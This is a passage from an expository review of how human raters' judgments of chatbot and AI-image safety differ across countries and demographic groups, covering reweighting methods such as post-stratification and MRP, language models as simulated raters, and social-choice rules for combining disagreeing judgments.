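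Cultural zone made no significant difference in two of the datasets. In one, 97% of raters belonged to the same zone, so its null result is weak evidence that zones agree. The other, CREHate, is more informative because people in five countries rated the same posts for toxicity. But three of those countries (the United States, Britain and Australia) are culturally close, so more distant populations could still differ.

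### Predicting one person from a group

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a person's group helps predict their ratings. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The safety ratings came from a part of DICES with 350 conversations and 104 raters.

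When the model had seen other ratings by the same person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Adding a number that identified the person improved them much more. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, these demographic details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain had come mainly from people whose combination of details was unique and therefore identified them.

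The test did not include country, and a model may fail to learn a pattern that does exist. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a person judges the way the average member of their group does. Orlikowski and other co-authors had called this mistake the ecological fallacy in a 2023 paper.

Attitudes to the particular item seem to predict ratings better. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three divisions of the data: whether the rater was happy to see the post and whether they thought someone should remove it. This finding is of limited use because wanting a post removed is close to rating it toxic.

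### How small averages can hide opposite verdicts

Suppose two groups of equal size each rate 1,000 chatbot replies. For 900 of the replies, 80% of each group approves. For the other 100, 70% of the first group approves but only 30% of the second does. The groups' overall approval rates are 79% and 75%, and group membership accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Yet the majority verdict on those 100 replies depends on which group the developer asks.

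If each group were stricter on 50 of those replies, the average gap would disappear, but the groups' verdicts would still differ on all 100. Hu and Collier's method could not have detected this pattern, because it assumes that a characteristic such as age has the same effect on every text. The 5% for cultural zones has the same limitation, since it measures only whether people from some zones are stricter overall.

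Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided cultures into four groups by whether people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they give more weight to physical and economic security or to self-expression. If a developer ignored raters' cultures, roughly 10% of items in the datasets would pass as safe even though at least one of the four groups would probably call them unsafe.

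The 10% figure does not apply to chatbots in general, because several of these datasets deliberately include items that divide people. A more ordinary set of replies would probably contain fewer such disagreements. The share also depends on how finely researchers split people into groups, because adding groups can raise but never lower the number of items that at least one group rejects.

Differences between individuals can also hide a difference between populations. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes to each of 40 questions. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in each answer, and guessing an answer from a person's group is right 60% of the time. But guessing the group from all 40 answers is right about 90% of the time, if the answers are unrelated within each group.

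Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in real data, using answers to an international values survey from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple statistical model identified a person's country from their answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A baseline is an average over many people, so individual differences mostly cancel out and the difference between groups remains. In the example, most of the first group says yes on every question and most of the second says no, even though group membership explains only 4% of the variation. The small percentages in the table are good evidence that a person's group is a poor guide to their individual judgment, but much weaker evidence that a baseline from one population will hold in another.

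### Offensiveness and bias

Baselines seem to generalise least well for judgments of offensiveness and bias. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied these judgments using images that AI systems generated from written prompts. They recruited 637 people in Britain and the United States, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and called the dataset DIVE. At least 20 people, and in some cases 30 or more, saw each of 1,000 images with its prompt. These participants rated on five-point scales how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

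The average differences were small. Women were more likely than men to give the higher harm score, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. If harm scores followed a bell curve, group membership would explain about 1.5% of the variation in those two groups' scores, which is similar to Hu and Collier's lower figures. The probability was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters.

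The gaps narrowed to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity when raters judged how harmful other people would find an image. Groups may agree more about what upsets people in general than about what upsets them personally. A developer who asks "Would people find this harmful?" could therefore overestimate how similar users' own reactions are.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated the small panels that many developers use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that one panel would usually call unsafe and the other safe. Of 450 images that might show bias, panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other raters passed. White raters passed 17 that non-White raters flagged. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

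Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly picked the same people. The researchers also favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. But chance less easily explains why raters from three ethnic minorities all flagged images for bias that White raters tended to miss. *Just a strange pic* (2025) offers one explanation, that women and non-White raters may be more sensitive to harm in image categories that more often depict them.

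The comparison across 21 countries gives more dramatic examples, but they are less reliable. Davani and colleagues describe a comment complaining about transgender athletes that most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found offensive, while most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the region around China did not. The regions therefore don't divide simply into the West and everywhere else.

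However, many of those majorities probably came from only three people. If every rater had tossed a coin, the eight regions would have split four against four on 27% of the comments. Davani and colleagues also found that regions disagreed more about comments that mention groups such as Christians or transgender people than about randomly chosen ones. This may be because cultures view these groups differently, or because individuals everywhere are more evenly divided about them. The gap between average scores in China and Egypt is stronger evidence of a difference between populations, because it draws on many people and comments.

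### Violence, sexual content and physical danger

Raters trained to apply a written safety policy had already judged the images in DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues compared these judgements with those of the more varied raters and found that the policy raters had passed many images the varied raters considered harmful, more often for bias than for violence or explicit sexual content. A baseline from a small trained group therefore generalised better for violent and explicit images than for biased ones, at least within Britain and the United States.

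South Asian raters still flagged several violent and explicit images that others passed, and Black raters did the same for violent images. The researchers didn't record the policy raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether training or culture explains what they missed.

People also seem to share a rough idea of what makes a request dangerous. In the 150 requests that Li and colleagues tested, signs of harm to children, self-harm or crime raised the scores most. Raters disagreed more about requests of medium to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in incidents of self-harm. The effect of possible harm to children varied slightly with raters' ethnicity, politics and sexual orientation. A small panel's baseline is therefore most likely to generalise to other populations for plainly harmless requests, and less likely to for requests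 with both dangerous and legitimate uses.

Evidence from other countries is thin. A 2021 study by Jialun Aaron Jiang and colleagues asked about 1,400 people in eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Vietnam, how severe they found 66 types of harmful content. When Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they could predict them better by including cultural zone, so populations differ in strictness even when researchers name the harm. They also note that DICES records the type of harm, so researchers could use DICES to check whether Americans and Indians agree more about dangerous advice than about insults.

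### Advice

People differ widely in which advice they prefer, even within one country. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as requests for help with travel or writing, and had them translated. Each participant saw 20 requests and chose the best of four answers to each.

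Most of the requests came with two answers that reflected opposing values, one balanced answer, and one written by an AI model. The opposing values were the same two pairs that Saakyan and colleagues used. For example, a chatbot can comfort a grieving user by appealing to faith, or by saying that healing takes time.

Overall, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but in all five countries a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. Replies designed for the average person in any of these countries would therefore not match what many people there prefer.

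Part of this spread comes from how the researchers measured it. Each person's position on a pair of values rests on only about seven answers, or fewer, because the main analysis left out cases where the person had chosen the AI model's answer. With so few answers, even people with identical preferences would have seemed to differ. The researchers also found that 21 AI models gave far more uniform answers than people did. But the researchers averaged each model's score over all the relevant requests, which makes models look more consistent than people.

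This doesn't explain why nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The researchers calculate that the models' scores matched only 41% of individual preferences. They also note that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional answer, or none that emphasised security. Raters who choose from such a set for a later baseline can't show that they would have preferred one.

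A person who prefers the religious answer may still find the secular one acceptable, so preferences are not quite acceptability judgments. Zhang and her colleagues have since released Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 choices from the same five countries. It gives researchers more varied answers to compare, but it too records preferences and doesn't show which answers people would reject.

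Advice about personal conflicts is the most relevant case for the 39% endorsement rate in the sycophancy study. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that collectivist cultures may encourage flattery as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist cultures may care more about sincerity. If so, the human rate could be higher in some countries than among American forum users. But this is a hypothesis about culture, not a measurement of how people in different countries rate the same affirming replies. The differences in dilemma judgments between Germany and China make it plausible that the rate would also vary, but they don't show in which direction or by how much.

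### Politics

Political judgments are likely to depend heavily on the population, but most of the evidence comes from one country. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises a user study in which people judged the political slant of AI models' answers. They preferred more neutral answers and perceived various models as left-leaning when thinking about American politics.

That finding may not transfer even if people everywhere prefer neutrality, because what counts as neutral depends on the centre of political opinion, which differs between countries. An answer that favours public health insurance, for example, might seem partisan to many Americans and unremarkable to many people in France. A developer who asked people in both countries whether an answer was neutral could therefore get two different baselines.

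Party support might also divide raters within a country far more sharply on fairness than on politeness, since Hu and Collier explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted. But voting differs from judging fairness, and a voter may recognise that a balanced answer is fair without agreeing with it.

### Style and overall preference

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested whether different groups rank AI models differently. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each person discussed a topic of their choice with two unnamed models at once and said which was better overall and on four narrower criteria. The researchers compared 28 models and calculated how much each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank.

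Age changed models' rankings the most, by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and first among older people in both the United States and Britain. In the United States, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

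Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some changes in rank would occur by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why models' ranks shifted about twice as far between age groups as between ethnic groups. But people of different ages may also have chosen different topics, so the shift might reflect what they asked the models to do as well as which answers they preferred. Letting people choose their own topics has this weakness, though it makes the conversations more realistic.

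Raters declared a tie between models 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. This may simply be because ordinary conversations seldom test safety. To find out whether two populations share a standard of safety, researchers would need to show them replies that might violate it.

The three researchers work for Prolific and recruited the participants through it. The company benefits if developers decide they need more varied raters. The researchers have published their data, which others have begun to use. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) draws on a larger version of the data, with about 174,000 votes on 33 models. The paper also reports that groups of voters on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, often differ in which of two models they prefer.

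These rankings show little about how style judgments vary around the world. The 1.4% figure for politeness also comes from American raters. The evidence supports using an age-balanced sample within Britain or the United States, but it can't show whether the resulting ranking would hold in Japan or Nigeria.

### People whom researchers have hardly asked

Most of these raters read well, use the internet and belong to a panel that pays them to answer questions. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they were highly proficient in reading and writing English. This let everyone judge the same comments, but it probably selected people with more education and more exposure to English-language media. If those people are more alike across countries than their neighbours are, the study understates the differences between countries.

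Even fluent readers may respond to a survey differently. About 6% of answers from North America, Western Europe and Oceania were "I do not understand this message", compared with 2% from sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. It seems unlikely that Americans understood the English comments less well. Perhaps they were more willing to admit confusion, while others guessed. The researchers excluded the "I do not understand" answers but couldn't identify guesses.

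Researchers have also struggled to recruit enough raters in some countries. Davani and colleagues wanted at least 100 people from each country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge AI answers, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they ran the study only in India, Brazil and Japan. Saakyan and colleagues report that the eight datasets have few raters from cultures that combine traditional values with an emphasis on self-expression, or from cultures that combine secular values with an emphasis on security.

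Rater panels also tend to have few older people. Davani and her colleagues set a minimum of 15% for people aged 50 and over in each region because this group is less active on crowdsourcing platforms, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 53 of their 530 recruits were that old. In Britain and the United States, age changed model rankings more than any other characteristic did, so a panel with few older people could give a misleading baseline even for its own country.

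The values survey that Agarwal and colleagues used shows that researchers can reach a wider public. It has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, generally collected face to face by trained interviewers. An interviewer can read a chatbot's reply aloud to someone who can't read, which an online panel rarely allows. But face-to-face interviews cost far more than an online panel, and the survey's questions are about family, work and religion, not about what a chatbot should say.

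## Whether a baseline can be extended to people who never rated

Researchers can correct for having too few old people on a panel, as long as it has some and they judge the way old people outside the panel do. If the panel has none, researchers have to get those judgments from another source, and some now use language models. Both methods cost much less than interviewing people in every country, but they depend on assumptions that the panel's own ratings can't test.

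### Reweighting the raters a panel has

Post-stratification means reweighting the answers of subgroups so that their shares match those of the target population. Researchers sort the raters into cells, such as young and old, and calculate the approval rate in each cell, $y_c$. They then look up each cell's share of the target population, $\pi_c$, usually in a census. The estimate for the target population is

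$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c.$$

Suppose 80% of a sample is young and 20% is old, and that 70% of the young raters and 40% of the old ones accept an AI output. The raw approval rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.64.$$

In a target population that is only 40% young, the estimate is

$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.52.$$

The output would meet a company's 50% approval requirement with either figure, but it would meet a 60% requirement only with the raw figure, not the reweighted one.

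The new figure is also less certain, because the few old raters now count for more than half of it. With 100 raters, the margin of error grows from about 9 points to about 13. Even with 1,000 raters, it would be about 4 points, so nobody could be sure that the output meets the 50% rule.

The method needs raters in every cell, an assumption that *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) states explicitly. Two genders, eight age bands, three ethnic groups and three levels of education make 144 cells, but one well-known set of chatbot safety ratings has only 104 raters. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) traces to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little, estimates cells with few raters by drawing on similar cells. If a panel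 includes only one old Asian graduate, for example, the model also uses the answers of other old people, other Asian people and other graduates.

MRP also requires researchers to know how many people in the target population have each combination of traits, as *Bounding MrP* (2026) points out. Suppose young graduates accept an output 90% of the time and everyone else 40%. A census might show that 40% of a country is young and 50% has a degree, but not how many young people have one. The share of young graduates could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and the country's acceptance rate from 40% to 60%.

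The traits that define the cells must also be related to the judgment. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) puts this first among the factors that matter. Age, gender and similar traits explain little of the variation in most sets of ratings, so reweighting by them will usually change a baseline only slightly. Country may matter more, but a panel from one country has no raters from other countries to reweight.

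### When people in the same cell judge differently

Post-stratification assumes that, among people with the same observed traits, responses have the same distribution in the survey as in the target population (*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, 2026).

Suppose the target population is in another country, where only 20% of old people accept the output, compared with 40% of the old people in the sample. The true approval rate there is

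$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.40.$$

The output fails both rules, yet the reweighted estimate is still 52%. Developers can't detect the mistake from the sample, because it includes nobody from that country. They also can't dismiss this possibility, because people in different countries judge the same dilemmas quite differently.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out a general theory of when researchers may apply a result from one population to another, which it calls transporting the result. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and want them to state the assumptions that would justify the inference.

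In their main example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ is the outcome and $z$ is age. The asterisk marks New York, and $do(x)$ means the researchers decide who gets the treatment. For a baseline, $x$ is the output researchers show raters and $y$ is a rater's verdict. The formula then does the same thing as post-stratification.

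Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams to show when the formula is valid. A diagram for a baseline could have arrows from "output" and "age" to "verdict", because both influence the verdict. A square marked S stands for whatever makes the two populations different. If the only arrow from S leads to age, the populations differ only in their age distribution, and reweighting by age gives the right answer.

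An arrow from S to the verdict would mean that people of the same age judge differently in the two populations, so reweighting by age would not be enough. If the developer knows the reason, such as religion, and has religious and non-religious raters of each age, it can reweight by age and religion together. Otherwise, it needs ratings from the target population. Leaving out the arrow assumes that people of the same age judge alike in both populations, and the developer should be able to defend that assumption.

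### Traits that stand in for other traits

Reweighting can fail even when age affects judgements the same way everywhere, if researchers record a stand-in for age instead of age itself. Suppose 70% of young people and 40% of older people would accept an output in both the sample and the target country, but researchers record only whether raters speak fluent English. Half the fluent speakers in the sample are young, so 55% of them accept the output. In the target country, 90% of fluent speakers are young, so 67% of them would accept it. Reweighting by fluency would wrongly apply the sample's 55% to fluent speakers in the target country.

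Pearl and Bareinboim also use language skills as an example, and show that researchers can't always decide from the data alone whether to reweight a result. Suppose New Yorkers have better language skills than people in Los Angeles. If people in the two cities are the same age, researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, they may need to reweight it. When nobody has recorded age, the data fit both explanations, so researchers need to know why the cities differ.

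*A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* applies a similar approach to behavioural research. In addition to the usual lists of limitations and calls for larger samples, it proposes simple graphical rules for working out which conclusions a cross-cultural study supports.

People who accept the same behaviour may also rate it differently because they interpret the question differently. Joseph Bulbulia, of Victoria University of Wellington, uses causal diagrams to show how such measurement errors can bias comparisons between cultures. He adds that a narrow target population is sometimes the right one. A study of elderly care, for example, should not recruit young children. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot serves only nurses has no reason to reweight its raters to match the general public.

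### Estimating how the whole world would do on a test

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to extend test results to the world's population so that they could compare AI systems with humanity instead of with whoever happened to take a test. They used language models to estimate what share of that population would answer each question correctly.

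They took questions and human results from five sources. For three of these, they also tested whether the models could estimate a full sample's success rate from one subgroup's rate, such as that of women or the pupils of one country. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, with the range across five models. The last column gives the error from assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

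| Source | Test takers | Questions | Models' error | Error without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a set of reasoning tests | About 97,000 people in the main sample, roughly 75% in the US | 25 | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 | 8.7–11.2 | Not given |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults | 13 | Not tested | Not given |
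| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in the US and Britain | 401 | Not tested | Not given |

The researchers asked a model to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer a test question correctly. They gave it the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. On one PISA question, for instance, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers told the model to consider schooling, age, forgetting and cognitive decline, and they tried 27 wordings of each request.

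Romero and colleagues call this a form of post-stratification, but the models only had to give a final percentage and a short explanation. They didn't have to estimate a rate for each demographic group and add them up, so nobody can separately check what a model assumed about, say, elderly farmers in India.

The models cut the error by 37% to 56% on ICAR. On TIMSS, the more varied test, only two of the five beat the simple assumption, and by less than a point. This comparison is rough because the averages cover somewhat different sets of questions and groups, but it gives little reason to prefer a model to the simple assumption on TIMSS.

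The check was also easier than estimating for the world, because the full sample included the subgroup. Women made up 66% of the main ICAR sample, so if men's success rate on a question were 10 percentage points higher than women's, the women's rate would be only 3.4 points below the full sample's.

More importantly, the check tests only extrapolation from a subgroup to the full sample, so it leaves extrapolation to the world's population untested. None of the five samples represents the hundreds of millions of adults who never went to school, so the results can't show whether the models estimate those people's success correctly.

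The models' estimates for the world population also disagree. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the test takers' success rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Romero and colleagues list these gaps as errors, although the world population would probably do worse than a sample made up mostly of students. But the two models can't both be right about how much worse, and no worldwide test exists to check their estimates against.

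Romero and colleagues also sorted countries by how well the models had done on TIMSS. The correlation between estimates and real results was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Egypt, Indonesia, Singapore and Finland. They attribute the difference to cultural distance from the countries that dominate the models' training data, and acknowledge a Western bias in the models. Finland's place in the second group suggests that school curricula matter too, a possibility they also mention. Sorting countries by performance will always produce a better and a worse group, but a correlation near zero is a serious failure for any method meant to work worldwide.

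### Why test questions are the easier case

If a model overestimates how many Egyptians would get the walking-speed question right, the comparison between AI systems and humanity will be inaccurate, but the correct answer to the question stays the same. Acceptability judgments have no correct answer independent of what people accept, so a wrong estimate of how many Egyptians would accept a reply produces a wrong standard for judging the chatbot.

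A model also has more information to use when it estimates test scores than when it estimates reactions to AI behaviour. More schooling usually helps people solve mathematics problems, so a population with less schooling will probably do worse. No comparable rule predicts whether that population will be more or less tolerant of a blunt refusal.

Romero and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by comparing their method to defining a unit of length. The average human foot could serve as a unit for measuring both feet and tables. This is a reasonable defence of a scale for comparing abilities, since a unit is still useful if it differs slightly from the true average. It wouldn't justify a claim that 52% of a population accepts an output, because that claim is either true or false of those people.

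### Language models as raters

*SimBench* directly tests whether language models can predict people's answers, using 45 models and 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. A model scores 100 if it predicts the exact share of people who chose each answer, and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer was equally popular. For example, if 80% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, a prediction of 62% scores about 40.

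The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better, so newer models may well score higher.

Scores fell when the models predicted a particular group's answers instead of the general population's. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

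Models matched people best where people agreed. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with near consensus but lowered them on the most divisive ones. Tuned models tend to give the same answer each time, which describes a divided population poorly.

Models can also agree with one another too much. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, nine AI models agreed among themselves more closely than people did on nine of ten questions about social media comments. On whether a comment was hate speech, agreement was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people, where 1 is perfect. A developer who replaced human raters with these models would conclude that a comment was less controversial than it is.

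### Exaggerated and invented group differences

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) studied particular demographic groups of raters, using 43,402 ratings from 971 people. These people had judged how offensive Reddit comments, how polite emails or how intimate tweets were. Twenty-three openly available models judged the same texts, with and without instructions to answer as someone of a given gender, age, race or education.

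Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The next table compares each group's real difference from the average rater with how much a profile changed instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Profile | Judgment | Real difference | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Offensiveness | −1.8 | −2.6 |
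| Black | Offensiveness | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Woman | Offensiveness | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Asian | Politeness | −2.7 | +2.9 |

When given a rater's profile, the models shifted their scores in the right direction for White and Black raters, but shifted them the wrong way for Asian raters and produced a difference for women that people's ratings did not show. Occhipinti and colleagues say the models exaggerated Black raters' difference by about half. That may overstate the problem, because without a profile the models were closest to White raters, and Black raters scored comments 7.0 points higher than White raters did. But the models still matched Black raters' judgments of offensiveness less well with the profile, because raising their scores took them further from people's ratings.

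The profiles sometimes improved the match for the wrong reason. The models had underrated politeness for everyone, and most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings even when a group didn't give higher scores.

Each text had only about six ratings, so the researchers had few people from any one group to compare with the models. All the texts were in English. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the most capable commercial systems.

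*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across regions in judgments of online content. In most of its tests, models matched men under 30 from sub-Saharan Africa least well and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania best. By contrast, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reports no demographic group whose harm ratings its model matched significantly better than others'. But its human raters hardly agreed with each other (average reliability was 0.07), so real differences between groups would have been hard to detect.

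### Filling in a missing group with a model trained without it

Suppose a company has ratings only from young people, who accept an output 70% of the time. The target population is 60% old, and 40% of its old people would accept the output. The company asks a language model to answer as an old person. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the real difference between young and old that the model reproduces. Its estimate for old people is then $0.70 - 0.30\lambda$, and the estimate for the whole population is

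$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times (0.70 - 0.30\lambda) = 0.70 - 0.18\lambda.$$

| Model's picture of old people | $\lambda$ | Estimated approval | 50% rule | 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as young people | 0 | 70% | Pass | Pass |
| Half the real difference | 0.5 | 61% | Pass | Pass |
| Accurate | 1 | 52% | Pass | Fail |
| Exaggerated by half | 1.5 | 43% | Fail | Fail |

The company can't learn $\lambda$ from young people's ratings. The error grows with the missing group's share of the population, and the company needs the method most when that share is large.

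Using a model to fill in old people's ratings becomes circular if the company trained the model on ratings from the young people already in the baseline. The model may have learned to treat their view of a good answer as everyone's, in which case $\lambda$ would be close to 0 and the company would be adding the young raters' opinions to the baseline a second time, under the label "old". A chatbot trained on the same ratings would probably pass, and the company could describe the result as weighted to match the population, even though no old person had rated anything.

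Defenders of simulated raters can reply that models learn about people mainly from the text they are trained on before anyone rates their answers, so a model could have learned things about old people that young raters never supplied. Occhipinti and colleagues provide some support for this. Before instruction tuning, ten of eleven models matched groups of raters better on average when given a profile. After tuning, the profiles made the match worse for Black, Asian and female raters. This suggests that tuning damages what the models had learned about some groups. The researchers didn't examine who had supplied the tuning data, so the result doesn't show that narrow rater pools were the cause.

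In *SimBench*, tuning improved the larger models' overall scores, probably because they followed the instructions better. So an untuned model is not necessarily the better substitute for a missing group.

A developer can check a model's predictions about a group by asking some of the group's members. If the model predicts that 55% of old people will accept an output and the true figure is 40%, a random sample of 100 old people will usually reveal the mistake. The developer could also measure the model's average error on a few outputs and use it to correct the predictions for the rest. But groups often agree about most outputs and disagree sharply about a few, so a correction based on ordinary outputs could miss the largest errors. The check should therefore include outputs on which the groups are likely to disagree.

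## Whose judgment should set the standard when populations disagree

A developer has to choose a constituency, meaning the people whose judgment sets the standard for a chatbot's replies, and a rule for combining their judgments. Even knowing exactly what share of every population would accept each reply would not settle these choices. If most people in one country accept a reply and most people in another reject it, no further survey can show which verdict the chatbot should follow.

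### Six candidates

Users have an obvious claim to set the standard, because they know what they want from a chatbot and its replies affect them. But their interests can conflict with other people's. A man who asks whether he was right to exclude his sister from a family decision may rate a flattering answer highly, but his sister doesn't get to rate it.

The standard could instead reflect the judgment of everyone the system affects, since people who suffer a harm are often the first to recognise it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from this group, which they call the stakeholder population. They add that some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, may need other people to represent them. This approach is difficult to apply to a widely used chatbot, which affects nearly everyone,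 though some people have far more at stake than others.

The public of a country or other jurisdiction can pass laws, enforce them and change its mind at the next election, which no panel of raters can do. But a chatbot also affects people in other countries, who have no vote there. Using the judgment of all humanity avoids that problem. However, if each person counts equally, India and China supply about a third of the votes, and a people of 50,000 has almost no influence.

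Qualified judges have the best claim to set the standard when a reply has consequences that lay people can't foresee, such as the effects of a drug dose. Their training doesn't settle disagreements about values, as the three psychiatrists showed.

The last candidate is a set of written rules, which raters only help to apply. The developer asks whether a reply breaks a particular rule, rather than whether it is acceptable. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares replies against a list of principles called a constitution, and its choices replace many human ratings in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But the developer still has to decide who should write the rules.

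A developer can consult different groups on different questions, such as doctors about doses, users about tone and the people affected about privacy. It then has to decide which kind of question each AI reply raises, and people may disagree about that too.

### Three ways of counting, three different winners

Choosing whose judgment counts doesn't settle the standard if those people disagree. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious leader. Three groups of equal size score three possible replies from 0 to 10, and the members of each group agree on every score. The scores are invented.

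| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Gentle joke | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Refusal | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5.7 |

The sharp joke wins a majority vote because two of the three groups like it best. The refusal has the highest average score. If the developer rules out any reply that a group strongly objects to, defined as a score of 2 or less, only the gentle joke is left.

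Under majority vote, Group 3 could lose every time, however strongly it feels. Averaging accounts for strength of feeling, but it also gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. If Group 3 had given the refusal 8 instead of 10, the refusal's average would have been 5.0 and the gentle joke would have won.

The third rule protects minorities, but the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If some members of Group 1 hate all jokes about religion and the developer counts them as a separate group, they can block the gentle joke too. Every reply then has a group that strongly objects to it, and the developer needs another rule to choose a reply.

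### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers already do this, often without noticing, when they train one model on many people's ratings.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
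| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.

Head-to-head votes produce a cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins. Each option therefore wins under one of these three well-known rules.

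In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever new rule can avoid all such trouble. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a rule has to turn people's rankings into one collective ranking. It considers four requirements:

- The rule gives a result for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
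- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Whether A is above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference between A and B always decides how the group ranks them, whatever everyone else prefers.

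Developers therefore have to give something up, though this doesn't make every collective standard arbitrary or unfair. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual choice is to weaken the last requirement. In the example of the 23 voters, the Borda count puts C above B when all three options are available. If A is withdrawn, B beats C by 13 points to 10, though nobody has changed their mind about B or C. A baseline built this way can therefore depend on which other replies the raters saw.

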